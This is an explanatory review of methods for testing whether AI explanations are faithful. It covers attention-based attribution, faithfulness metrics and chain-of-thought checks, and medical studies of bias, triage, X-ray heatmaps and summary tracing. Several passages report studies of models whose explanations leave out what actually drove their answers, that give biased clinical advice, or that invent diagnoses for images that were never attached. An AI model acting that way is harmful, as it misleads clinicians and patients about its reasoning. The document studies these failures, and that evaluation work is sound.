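The *linear datamodeling score* tests all the scores, not just the highest. The evaluator removes many random combinations of sources, adds up the scores of the sources that remain each time, and computes the rank correlation between these totals and the measured probabilities. Suppose sources A, B and C score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Keeping A and B gives a total of 0.9, A and C 0.7, and B and C 0.4. If the measured probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the method has ranked the first combination correctly but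 swapped the other two, so the correlation is 0.5.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with averaged attention, gradients, and a method that runs up to 256 removals on every new text. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini to summarise news and answer questions. They also tested which written thoughts of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model had influenced its final response. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients on both metrics. It did about as well as the removal method, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those from the task itself, so an evaluator may not need many medical cases to explain a medical answer.

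The amount of compute saved depends on how many answers she wants to explain. The other method needs at least 32 runs per answer to do comparably well, so the 64,000 training runs would be enough to explain 2,000 answers that way. After training, each new answer takes only a fraction of a run.

The scores also helped the model answer questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires information from two passages mixed in with several irrelevant ones. When the researchers kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the model again, its answers improved more than when they chose passages by averaged attention or by 32 removals per question.

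So attention can predict the effect of removing part of the input, once someone has calibrated it against real removals. This helps reconcile the results of 2019. Serrano and Smith found a noisy signal in attention, and much of the noise in a transformer seems to come from treating all heads alike.

The calibration needs new coefficients for each new model. A high coefficient doesn't prove that a head helped to produce the answer, because a head can attend to the right words without affecting the answer. The researchers trained and tested the method by hiding text from the model, so any odd behaviour that this causes also affects the method.

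Adding up scores also works poorly for redundant evidence. Suppose two sentences in a patient's notes report the same test result. The model gives its diagnosis a probability of 0.9 if the input includes at least one of them and 0.1 if it includes neither. The best additive fit gives each sentence a score of 0.4, even though removing either one alone wouldn't change the probability. A doctor who wants to know whether the diagnosis depends on a particular sentence would still have to delete that sentence and run the model again.

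## Checking a metric before relying on its score

Two faithfulness metrics can give the same explanation very different scores, and an evaluator usually can't tell which score is right, because nobody knows what caused the model's answer. According to *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful reasoning, researchers can only approximate the truth, by building cases in which they know the cause or having experts judge the explanations. In both kinds of check, some popular metrics have done no better than chance.

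### Making the reason known

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, build such cases by editing the facts a model uses. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they give one copy of the model the new fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another the new fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should now answer no, but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation and "Rihanna is a lawyer" an unfaithful one.

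The researchers then score both explanations on that copy with the metric they are testing, and repeat this for many questions. The metric's *diagnosticity* is the share of questions for which the faithful explanation gets the higher score. Random scores would give about 0.50.

In the main experiments, the edit is only a sentence in the prompt, with an instruction to treat it as a new fact. (A follow-up used MEMIT, a method that changes the model's weights.) The explanations are also artificial, because the researchers prepared them to mention the edited fact, which edited models don't always do in their own explanations.

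Rihanna's question belongs to the fact-checking task, one of four. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". An edit makes Lyon the capital of France, so the model can only rely on Paris being a French city. In object counting, the model gives the number of fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". An edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, which leaves the answer at two. The multi-hop task needs several facts, such as how many children each of two actors has.

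The four tasks and two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, give eight combinations. The table shows each metric's lowest and highest diagnosticity across these combinations. The last four metrics measure how the answer's probability changes when a chain of thought is damaged or reworded. The columns come from two versions of the paper. The earlier version counted a tie between the two explanations as a failure, and the published version counts it as half a success.

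| Metric | What it looks at | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | Whether the explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer | 0.000 | Not tested |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps a small model guess the answer | 0.005 to 0.077 | 0.499 to 0.512 |
| CC-SHAP | Whether the same tokens contribute to answer and explanation | 0.318 to 0.939 | 0.318 to 0.939 |
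| Early answering | Cutting the reasoning short | 0.286 to 0.752 | 0.435 to 0.859 |
| Adding mistakes | Putting an error into the reasoning | 0.405 to 0.599 | 0.402 to 0.639 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the reasoning | 0.509 to 0.609 | 0.385 to 0.556 |
| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.266 to 0.824 | 0.561 to 0.893 |

In the earlier version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava conclude that all the metrics often fail to beat a random baseline. But in the published version, the filler tokens metric is the most reliable, scoring significantly above 0.50 in all eight combinations.

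The new rule for ties can't explain all of this. On fact-checking with Gemma, the score for filler tokens rose from 0.280 in the earlier version to 0.893 in the published one. Even if every failure in the earlier version had been a tie, counting each as half a point would have raised the score only to 0.64. The published version notes that it matters a great deal whether the metric uses the fall in the answer's probability or the size of the change in either direction, so that choice may have changed.

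### Why word insertion scored zero

An explanation fails the word-insertion test only if the inserted word changes the answer and the explanation leaves that word out. Here the researchers prepared both explanations before inserting the word, so neither would mention it. Both therefore fail if the answer changes and pass if it doesn't. Since every pair ties, the metric scores 0.000 under the earlier rule.

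A metric that always scored the unfaithful explanation higher would get 0.000 too, which makes the figure easy to misread. Counting ties as half a success separates the two cases:

diagnosticity = (wins + ½ × ties) / pairs

The metric that always ties now gets 0.50, and the one that is always wrong still gets 0. So word insertion's zero shows that it can't distinguish between these explanations, but isn't evidence that it scores unfaithful ones higher. The test may also be unfair to the metric, which requires the model to write a new explanation after the insertion. That explanation would replace both prepared ones, leaving no pair to compare. Zaman and Srivastava dropped the metric from the published version for this reason.

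Simulatability has nearly the same problem. On fact-checking with Qwen, it scored 0.013 in the earlier version and 0.501 in the published one. If only the rule for scoring ties changed, the metric was right in 1.3% of pairs, wrong in 1.1% and tied in 97.6%. The observer had to guess the model's answer to the same question, and "researcher" and "lawyer" both suggest that the answer is no. This result is weak evidence about normalized simulatability gain, which uses related questions. Asking "Is Rihanna a researcher?" would separate the two explanations, since only an observer who had read the faithful one would expect the edited model to say yes.

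Each of the four metrics that alter the reasoning was tested in a yes-or-no version, which records whether the answer changes, and a continuous version, which measures how far the answer's probability moves. Switching to continuous scores raised Qwen's diagnosticity, averaged over the four metrics and four tasks, from 0.08 to 0.55 in the paper's earlier version, but only from 0.50 to 0.58 in the published one. Yes-or-no scores produce many ties, and most of the original gain came from the way the formula treated them.

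The remaining results are uneven. The score for filler tokens rose from 0.500 to 0.828 on fact-checking, while the score for paraphrasing got worse on three of the four tasks. An evaluator who reports diagnosticity should also give the numbers of wins, ties and losses, because the single figure hides this breakdown.

### Edits that don't take

The method assumes that the edited model uses the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. The faithful explanation should have lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. It did in nearly all pairs on fact-checking but in fewer than half on the analogy task, probably because the edits there contradict very well-known facts, such as the capital of France. The researchers call the analogy results unreliable, and both extremes for CC-SHAP in the table (0.318 and 0.939) come from that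 task.

In fact-checking, the model's answer also shows whether the edit worked. If the edit had no effect, the model would answer that Rihanna is a singer. In the other three tasks, the correct answer is the same with and without the edit, so a model could answer correctly without using the new fact.

The good result for filler tokens also depends on the setup. With edits to Qwen's weights, the filler-token metric scored 0.498 on fact-checking and 0.496 on object counting. With explanations that Qwen wrote, it scored between 0.485 and 0.528 on all four tasks. Scores also vary with model size, in no clear pattern. Paraphrasing scored 0.488 on fact-checking with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.292 with the 32-billion version and 0.758 with the 72-billion version.

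The filler tokens metric can do well without testing whether the answer depended on the reasoning. Its best variant, which reached 0.948 on fact-checking with Qwen, replaces the whole explanation with one short run of dots, so the damaged text is identical for both explanations. Suppose the probability of "no" is 0.96 after the faithful explanation, 0.90 after the unfaithful one, and 0.70 after the dots. The scores are 0.26 and 0.20, and subtracting the same 0.70 from both doesn't change which is higher. As long as both explanations lead to the same answer, the metric gives the higher score to the one after which the model is more confident. This is still a reasonable way to spot an explanation that contradicts the prompt.

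### Checks against human labels and other metrics

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) checked a metric against human labels. The metric removes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the answer's probability changes. Annotators had marked about 1,300 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, and 633 of these had all the data needed for the test. A faithful chain should have scored higher than an unfaithful one more than half the time, but it did so only 34.9% of the time.

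A model that has really solved a problem may be able to work out the answer again when a step of its reasoning is missing, so removing the step has little effect. A model that chose its answer in advance and wrote the reasoning to justify it may not recover so easily. If so, the metric measures how strongly the answer depends on the written reasoning, and strong dependence isn't necessarily a sign that the reasoning is faithful.

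The labels have a weakness too, since annotators can't see what happened inside the model. Of the chains they marked unfaithful, 69% ended in a wrong answer. Calling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful would have scored 0.696 on the same scale, easily beating the metric. The annotators may partly have been marking bad reasoning. But the metric's scores also ran in the wrong direction on chains that the researchers produced by planting a hint, without using annotators (0.389 for a Llama model and 0.251 for a Qwen model). The supposedly genuine chains in that test came from questions the model could solve without a hint, so the test is better evidence for the suggested mechanism than for the labels.

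A metric that damages the reasoning may do well in one check while a closely related one fails another partly because the checks make different comparisons. Zaman and Srivastava compare two explanations of the same question, so the difficulty of the question cancels out. Angdembay and colleagues compare explanations of different questions, and easy questions get low scores. Someone who uses such a metric to rank models, or to find suspicious cases in a large collection, is in the second situation.

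Researchers have also compared metrics with each other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to do better on one of the four metrics that alter the reasoning, then measured the other three. These improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another, so training on one metric often failed to improve another. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30 between its new metric and existing ones, on one model and one dataset. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models that the researchers expected to differ in faithfulness. All the metrics distinguished the two models, but one ranked them in the wrong order.

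### Self-consistency and inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank raise an objection that could apply even to a metric that passes all these checks. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, they argue that consistency between a model's outputs is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might produce its answers and explanations by separate processes that training has brought into agreement. It would then pass the tests even though its explanations did not describe how it reached its answers. Parcalabescu and Frank apply the same criticism to their own metric, CC-SHAP, which they present as only a step closer to the model's workings.

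Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison of tests on 11 models and five tasks gives the argument some support. For one Llama 2 model on a single task, the share of explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer, whatever the researchers did to the input or the reasoning, so it scored 100% on tests where a changed answer counts against faithfulness and 0% on tests where it counts in favor. When they repeated the tests three times on seven models, most results also varied a lot between runs, because the models wrote different explanations each time.

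These disagreements show that the tests measure different things, but some of them may still measure something real. If changing a patient's age reliably changes the answer, then age influenced the answer, however the network produced it. An explanation that leaves out age is incomplete, and knowing the network's weights wouldn't change that. The objection is stronger when a model passes, because passing shows that the explanation names the right parts of the input, but the explanation may still misdescribe how the model used them.

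*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives more practical reasons to doubt that existing faithfulness tests suit self-explanations. A model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, and a missing comma can change its answer. Editing the input may also not have the effect the evaluator intended, because the model can rely on what it learned in training, refuse to answer, or react to something artificial in the edited text.

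Repeated sampling deals with the varying answers, and a paraphrase baseline deals with the sensitivity to wording, but the problem with edited inputs is harder to fix. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to models that still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it. They admit that this can itself be evidence of unfaithfulness, since an explanation that cited those words can't have included everything the answer was based on.

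Their position paper, which contains no experiments, recommends judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. For example, researchers could compare people's decisions with and without the explanations. But the paper states that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so the proposal still depends on some test of faithfulness.

### Is prediction enough?

Mayne and colleagues argue that explanations benefit users mainly by teaching them to predict how the model will behave on related inputs. For example, a doctor who uses a diagnostic model wants to know what it will do with her next patient and has little use for an account of its weights. On this view, an evaluator can measure how well explanations help users predict the model's behavior without settling what happens inside it.

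Their own results show the limits of this reply, because explanations from another model helped almost as much as the model's own. A doctor may not mind, since another model's explanation is still useful to her if it predicts well. But Parcalabescu and Frank would expect this result, since another model's explanation can't have come from the process that produced the answer.

Mayne and colleagues also warn that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Suppose a model ignores a drug allergy in one case out of 200. An observer who never predicts this error is right 99.5% of the time, so explanations that perfectly warned of it would raise the observer's accuracy by only half a percentage point. Prediction is therefore a sensible standard for deciding whether to rely on a model in ordinary cases, but anyone who suspects a rare or hidden fault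 has to look for it directly.

### A worked report

The report below shows how an evaluator might combine these measures. **The hospital, the model and every number are invented.** The model reads a note about a patient with chest pain, answers "urgent" or "not urgent", and then explains its answer. Its weights are open, so the evaluator can read the probability of each answer directly.

| Item | Entry (invented numbers) |
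|---|---|
| Question | Does a patient's age change the answer, and do the explanations mention it? |
| Edits | 200 notes on patients in their seventies, with the age changed to 45. A nurse read every edited note and replaced 14 that no longer made sense |
| Noise floor | A second run changes no answers. Paraphrasing the same share of tokens changes 9% of them and lowers the average probability of "urgent" by 0.01 |
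| Effect | The new age changes 21% of answers, 12 points more than paraphrasing (95% interval 6 to 18). The average probability of "urgent" falls by 0.16 (0.12 to 0.20) |
| Match with stated reasons | 12% of explanations cite age. The correlation between effects and citations over five concepts is 0.39 |
| Simulatability gain | 0.20 over 500 pairs of notes (0.04 to 0.36), and −0.20 over the 100 pairs that differ in age (−0.47 to 0.07) |
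| Check of the simulatability measure | 62 wins, 30 ties and 8 losses in 100 pairs of explanations, a diagnosticity of 0.77 |
| Attention win rate | 68% when the rest of the text is deleted (64 to 72), and 47% when it is replaced (43 to 51) |

The interval for the effect takes account of the fact that both edits use the same notes. The new age alone changed the answer in 34 notes, the paraphrase alone in 10, and both did in 8. The difference is 24 notes out of 200, or 12 points. Its standard error is

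√(34 + 10 − 24²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.032

and 1.96 standard errors either way give 6 to 18 points.

To check the simulatability measure, the evaluator added an invented hospital rule to 100 notes and confirmed that it changed the model's answers. She then compared how well two explanations, one citing this rule and one citing a different rule, helped an observer predict the model's answers to related notes.

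Age clearly affects the answers more than rewording does. This may be appropriate, because older patients with chest pain are at higher risk, but a clinician would have to judge whether the effect is too large. The explanations are at fault because they seldom mention age. This problem is worse than the correlation of 0.39 makes it look, as the figures for the five concepts show.

| Concept (invented numbers) | Change in probability of "urgent" | Explanations that cite it |
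|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.16 | 12% |
| Heart tracing | 0.14 | 90% |
| Type of pain | 0.10 | 85% |
| Blood pressure | 0.05 | 40% |
| Sex | 0.01 | 2% |

Without age the correlation would be 0.97. The explanations describe the model well except for the concept with the largest effect.

This also explains why the simulatability gain is positive overall even though the explanations leave out age. They help an observer predict how the model will react to a different heart tracing or type of pain. For pairs that differ in age, the gain is negative, which suggests that the explanations mislead the observer, but the interval includes zero. The evaluator can report no sign of a benefit for these pairs, and would need about 400 of them to halve the interval's width.

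Suppose the attention map highlights age in most notes. The finding about age doesn't depend on the map, and the evaluator shouldn't present the map as confirmation, because it beats random selections of words only when the rest of the text is deleted. She can't tell which of the two win rates is closer to the truth, so she should report both and draw no conclusion from the map.

She can therefore tell the hospital that age affects this model's answers for patients in their seventies with chest pain, and that its explanations usually leave this out. Her tests don't show how the model uses age internally, or whether these findings hold for other complaints. If the developer updates the model, she will have to run the tests again.

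## Use in healthcare

Most counterfactual tests in healthcare look for bias by changing details of the patient's identity. Attention has mainly been used to produce heatmaps on medical images and to link the sentences of a summary to the notes they are based on.

### Changing the patient

In one of the largest tests of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Mahmud Omar, Shelly Soffer and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The researchers compared these with a baseline from physicians and with each model's answer to the same case with no background given. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated, according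 to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those described as low- or middle-income. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 flagged the patient for mental health screening every time, whereas GPT-4o flagged comparable groups 41% to 73% of the time. The researchers also inserted one invented medical detail into each case. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, but an extra instruction in the prompt cut this to under 8%. Because one instruction can make that much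 difference, a hospital needs to test a model with the prompt it will use.

*EQUITRIAGE* reports how often swapping a patient's gender changed a model's urgency rating, and in which direction. This flip rate ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%, depending on the model. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, but its changes went against men slightly more often than against women. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. A hospital that looked only at flip rates would have worried most about Nemotron. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the flip rate for four of the five and made all five match hospital staff's ratings less closely.

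The same two researchers then studied pain treatment, where human bias is well documented. In the United States, patients from racial minorities get less pain treatment than White patients, and in one sample of White medical students and residents, half held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, some in several settings, on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. Each case had eight versions, for men and women of four races. The text either stated race and sex or only suggested them, mainly through the patient's name.

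None of Young and Matthews's 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. Since failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, Young and Matthews also calculated how large a difference they could rule out. In 237 of 238 comparisons on the 50 clinician-written cases, they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in pain rated from 0 to 10. They were less certain about opioids, for which they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in the first part of the study, which used only six cases.

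The opioid dose depended far more on the model than on the patient. The White man got the high dose in 6% of Gemma 3 12B's answers and 93% of Llama 3.2 3B's.

The study also shows that an evaluator can easily choose the wrong noise floor. Young and Matthews gave both versions of a case the same *seed*, a number that fixes the random draws in sampling, so that much of the random variation would cancel out. With explicit labels and the same seed, changing the patient's identity changed 5.7% of Gemma's decisions about strong opioids. Running an unchanged prompt with a new seed changed 17.9%. These figures can't be compared to measure the effect of identity, because only the second includes the effect of a new seed. Changing both the identity and the seed changed 19.3% of the decisions, and this is the figure to compare with 17.9%.

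An early version of the cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of their answers. Young and Matthews removed the rating because a copied number can't reveal a bias. Real notes often include the patient's rating, so in practice any bias might show up in the choice of drug and not in the rated severity.

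The null result is limited because the panel didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, every case used one prompt format, and no clinician reviewed the six cases that the researchers wrote with the help of a language model. The result is also compatible with the earlier findings. A model can treat Black and White patients alike when it rates pain and still send gay patients to a psychiatrist too often, so a null result for one decision is weak evidence about other decisions.

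### Deciding in advance which edits should matter

When a counterfactual test changes a patient's sex or age, a different answer may be medically correct rather than biased. Lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman could mean an ectopic pregnancy, so a model that gave a man the same list of possible diagnoses would be making a mistake. Age changes the probability of most serious diseases. Clinicians therefore have to decide before the test which edits should leave the answer unchanged and in which direction the others should change it.

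If evaluators wait until they have seen the results to decide how much a label should change the advice, they can find a justification for almost anything. For example, depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people, which someone could use to defend GPT-5's screening flags. A baseline from physicians makes such a defense harder. Even if some extra screening is justified, six or seven times the appropriate rate isn't. Homelessness is a harder case, because a patient with nowhere to recover may need a hospital bed. Two physicians could reasonably disagree about how much the advice should change, and evaluators should record that disagreement before running the test.

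Researchers can also write cases in which a characteristic shouldn't matter. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) used standard clinical texts and guidelines to write cases whose first diagnostic steps are the same for men and women with identical findings. The study asked four models for possible diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. Another experiment left out the patient's sex and told the model to answer "male" or "female". Because nothing in these cases indicates the patient's sex, a consistent preference for one answer must come from the model's own assumptions.

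Race can be relevant too. One of Young and Matthews' six cases was a sickle cell crisis, and sickle cell disease is much more common in Black patients than in White ones. A model might rate a Black patient's pain higher because the diagnosis is more plausible. Leaving this case out didn't change any of their conclusions.

Another check is to remove the characteristic and see whether the model gets worse. *EQUITRIAGE* removed name, age and gender from the cases, and the flip rate of Google's Gemini-3-Flash fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when an identical case was run twice. This drop is expected, because without the name and gender the two versions should read the same. Gemini's agreement with the hospital's ratings fell by only 2.3%, so on average these details added little to its accuracy. They may still be essential in a few cases, which an average would hide.

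### Changing how the patient writes

Some edits change how a patient's message is written but not the patient's identity. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used a language model to alter patients' messages in nine ways, for example by adding typos, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or colourful language, while keeping all the clinical facts. Four models then recommended whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a resource such as a lab test. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, all nine edits made the models recommend managing at home 7% to 9% more often. Colourful language had the largest effect.

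Random noise can produce a shift in the same direction for all nine edits. If a model recommends home care in 10% of cases and an edit reverses one in ten of its answers at random, the model will then recommend home care in 18% of cases, because it has many more "no" answers than "yes" answers to reverse. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model gave each answer before the edit, and how much an ordinary paraphrase would have changed those rates.

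The models also made about 7% more errors for female patients, even after the researchers removed every explicit gender cue, such as "she". The models may have inferred the patient's gender from the rest of the message, or the women in the dataset may have had conditions that are harder to judge.

*The MedPerturb Dataset*, the follow-up study, compared the models with 36 medical students, who answered the same three questions. No student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers measured stability by *mutual information*, which is how much the answers to the original cases reveal about the answers to the edited ones. The students scored higher than the models, so the researchers concluded that these edits influence models more than people.

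Mutual information is a poor test of that conclusion, which may still be right. It can't be high when nearly all the answers are the same, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommends it in 2% of cases and never changes an answer would score only 0.10 nats. A person who recommends it in 40% of cases and reverses one answer in five, half of them in each direction, would score about 0.18 and so appear more stable than the model.

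Other people's opinions can affect the advice more than the patient's style does. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases under 16 conditions each. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). An odds ratio of 11.7 would raise a 10% chance of getting the less urgent advice to about 57%, and the interval corresponds to anything from 29% to 80%. Race and gender had no significant effect, although the researchers couldn't rule out differences large enough to matter.

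The tool also recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of the emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. A doctor who checked only whether the explanation mentioned the right findings would have found nothing wrong. The explanation gave no reason for waiting despite those findings, so it can't have been a full account of how the model reached its advice.

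### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

A vision-language model processes images as well as text. It divides an image into patches and converts them into tokens, so an evaluator can use a heatmap to show the attention from the last word of the question to each patch. If the model reports an enlarged heart, a heatmap that highlights the heart is reassuring.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether that reassurance is justified. Their main model was MedGemma 4B, in its original form and in two fine-tuned versions. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL, a general one. They compared the heatmaps with boxes radiologists had drawn on 637 cases from PadChest, a public collection of X-rays, and with exact outlines for 643 samples from CheXlocalize, another collection.

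The original MedGemma's heatmaps overlapped less with the true boxes (0.037) than with control boxes that were shifted (0.042), randomly sized (0.048) or placed far away (0.052). Without these controls, the score of 0.037 would have been hard to interpret.

A radiologist's box marks where a person would look, but the model might have used something else. The researchers therefore also covered the patches of each X-ray with grey, one at a time, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. This gives a second map, which shows the patches that mattered to the answer. A grid of 16 by 16 patches takes 256 runs per image. The table compares the two maps on the PadChest cases.

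| Model | Rank correlation between the two maps | Share of attention inside the radiologist's box | Share of the patch-hiding map inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. It is also the only model whose heatmap correlates positively with its patch-hiding map, so someone who saw only the correlations might choose it. However, the two maps agree only slightly, the patch-hiding map is almost empty, and neither map could explain answers that hardly depend on the image. An evaluator should therefore run the model without the image before drawing any heatmap.

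Other models have shown the same fault more obviously. Sapio (2026) reports in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* that Siddharth Vohra asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about medical images he hadn't attached. In 18% of nearly 11,700 responses, the model invented a diagnosis instead of asking for the image. Claude almost always diagnosed melanoma for a 65-year-old White man with a mole, and GPT-5 named sarcoidosis for about 77% of young Black patients. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so such demographic knowledge could be a sensible starting point if there were an image to look at.

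Sadanandan and Behzadan present good evidence that the heatmaps are unfaithful, but it is less consistent than they suggest. On a third dataset, the correlations for the MedGemma models were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. It is safer to say that attention is nearly unrelated to the effect of hiding a patch than that the two are opposed. Hiding one small patch may also have little effect when a finding, such as an enlarged heart, covers many patches. Attention sinks in the empty background could account for some of the negative correlations, since the researchers averaged attention over all heads.

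Their positive controls are also weaker than they seem. The researchers ran their tests on two older image classifiers trained on chest X-rays to show that the tests could identify a good heatmap. Both classifiers gave significantly better results with the true outlines than with shuffled ones. But only 20.9% of the weight in DenseNet's heatmaps fell inside the radiologists' outlines, about the same as for the attention of the fully fine-tuned MedGemma (21.4%). DenseNet's hottest point fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time, less often than MedGemma's (42.9%). The researchers don't report the correlation with the patch-hiding map for either classifier, so the most important test of faithfulness has no positive control.

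Grey squares are also a crude edit, because no real X-ray contains them. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) removed the lesion itself in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. If the model still reports the lesion, its answer can't have depended on the lesion being in the image. Physicians read the images without knowing the labels, the kind of edit or the models' answers, although two of these physicians also co-wrote the study.

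### Attention to the right part of the image

In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked with three doctors to build a set of about 28,000 questions on 13,962 medical images, marking the region each question is about. They then divided the attention a model gave that region by the amount an average region of the same size would get. If a region covers 10% of the image and gets 15% of the attention, the ratio is 1.5. All eight medical models they tested had lower ratios on medical images than on everyday photographs.

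Like any comparison with marked evidence, this comparison measures plausibility. Qwen3-VL would probably have looked best by this measure on the PadChest cases because it put a larger share of its attention inside the radiologists' boxes than the other models did, but only 3% of its patch-hiding map fell inside them. Liu and colleagues considered hiding parts of the images instead, but that would have required running the model again for every hidden part.

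One experiment gives some evidence about whether attention affects the model's answers. The researchers used the heads that respond most to the image to decide which regions were relevant, then blocked the model's attention to the rest. The model's answers improved across six sets of medical questions. This is better evidence about faithfulness than the attention ratios are, because blocking attention should have made no difference if attention to the blocked regions had played no part in the answers.

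### Tracing a summary to its sources

Attention has been used for longer in medical text. Medical coding software reads a hospital note and assigns standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, and human coders need to see which words support each code. In 2024, Joakim Edin and colleagues combined attention with gradients and trained the model to withstand small changes to its input. Its explanations were about as good as those of a model trained on evidence marked by people, which is expensive to collect.

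*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ClinTrace, which links each sentence of a summary to its sources using the attention weights that the model computes while writing. For each new token, the method averages the weights over all heads and layers, adds them up for each source sentence, and picks the sentence with the highest total. It then links a summary sentence to every source sentence that was picked for enough of its tokens. The totals also give each summary sentence a *groundedness score*, which is low when the attention from its tokens is spread thinly over the source. A low score may mean that the model made the sentence up.

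In one example, a consultation summary stated that the doctor had stressed the need for further investigation. The doctor had not said anything like this, and the sentence got the lowest score in the summary.

The researchers tested HuatuoGPT-Vision, which has had extra training on medical data, and Qwen3, a general model, on 3,265 radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations. The F1 score penalizes both missed and false links, and a perfect score is 100. The detection score is the chance that an unsupported sentence gets a lower groundedness score than a supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

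| | HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Links to source, radiology reports (F1) | 97.2 | 92.2 |
| Links to source, conversations (F1) | 94.1 | 88.5 |
| Detection of unsupported sentences, by attention | 0.767 | 0.586 |
| Detection of unsupported sentences, by text similarity | 0.764 | 0.697 |
| Sentences fully supported by the source | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The links are far better than the ones the models gave when the researchers asked them to cite their own sources. Those scored between 29 and 42. With HuatuoGPT, attention was no better than a simple comparison of wording at flagging unsupported sentences, and with Qwen it was clearly worse. Even Qwen's 0.586 somewhat overstates how well attention did, because the researchers tried six ways of combining the token scores and reported the best one for each model. For Qwen, only that one was much better than chance.

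Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training makes attention more informative. That is possible, but the two models also come from different generations of the Qwen family. Comparing one model before and after medical training would be a better test.

One proposal is to hold back the 20% of sentences with the lowest scores for a clinician to check. With HuatuoGPT, this raises the share of fully supported sentences among the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%. Out of 3,000 sentences, a clinician would check 600, and about 490 of them would lack full support, so checking them would be worthwhile. But about 660 of the other 2,400 sentences, more than one in four, would also lack full support. If she assumed these 2,400 sentences were safe, she could be worse off than without the method.

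A sentence with a correct link can still misstate its source. Only 63% of HuatuoGPT sentences with correct links had full support in the source, compared with 42% of those with incorrect links. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged both the links and the support, and the researchers checked only 100 of its judgments by hand. They also note that high attention to a source is consistent with the model using it but doesn't prove that it did. This limitation hardly matters to a clinician who wants to find the original passage quickly, because she will read it herself.

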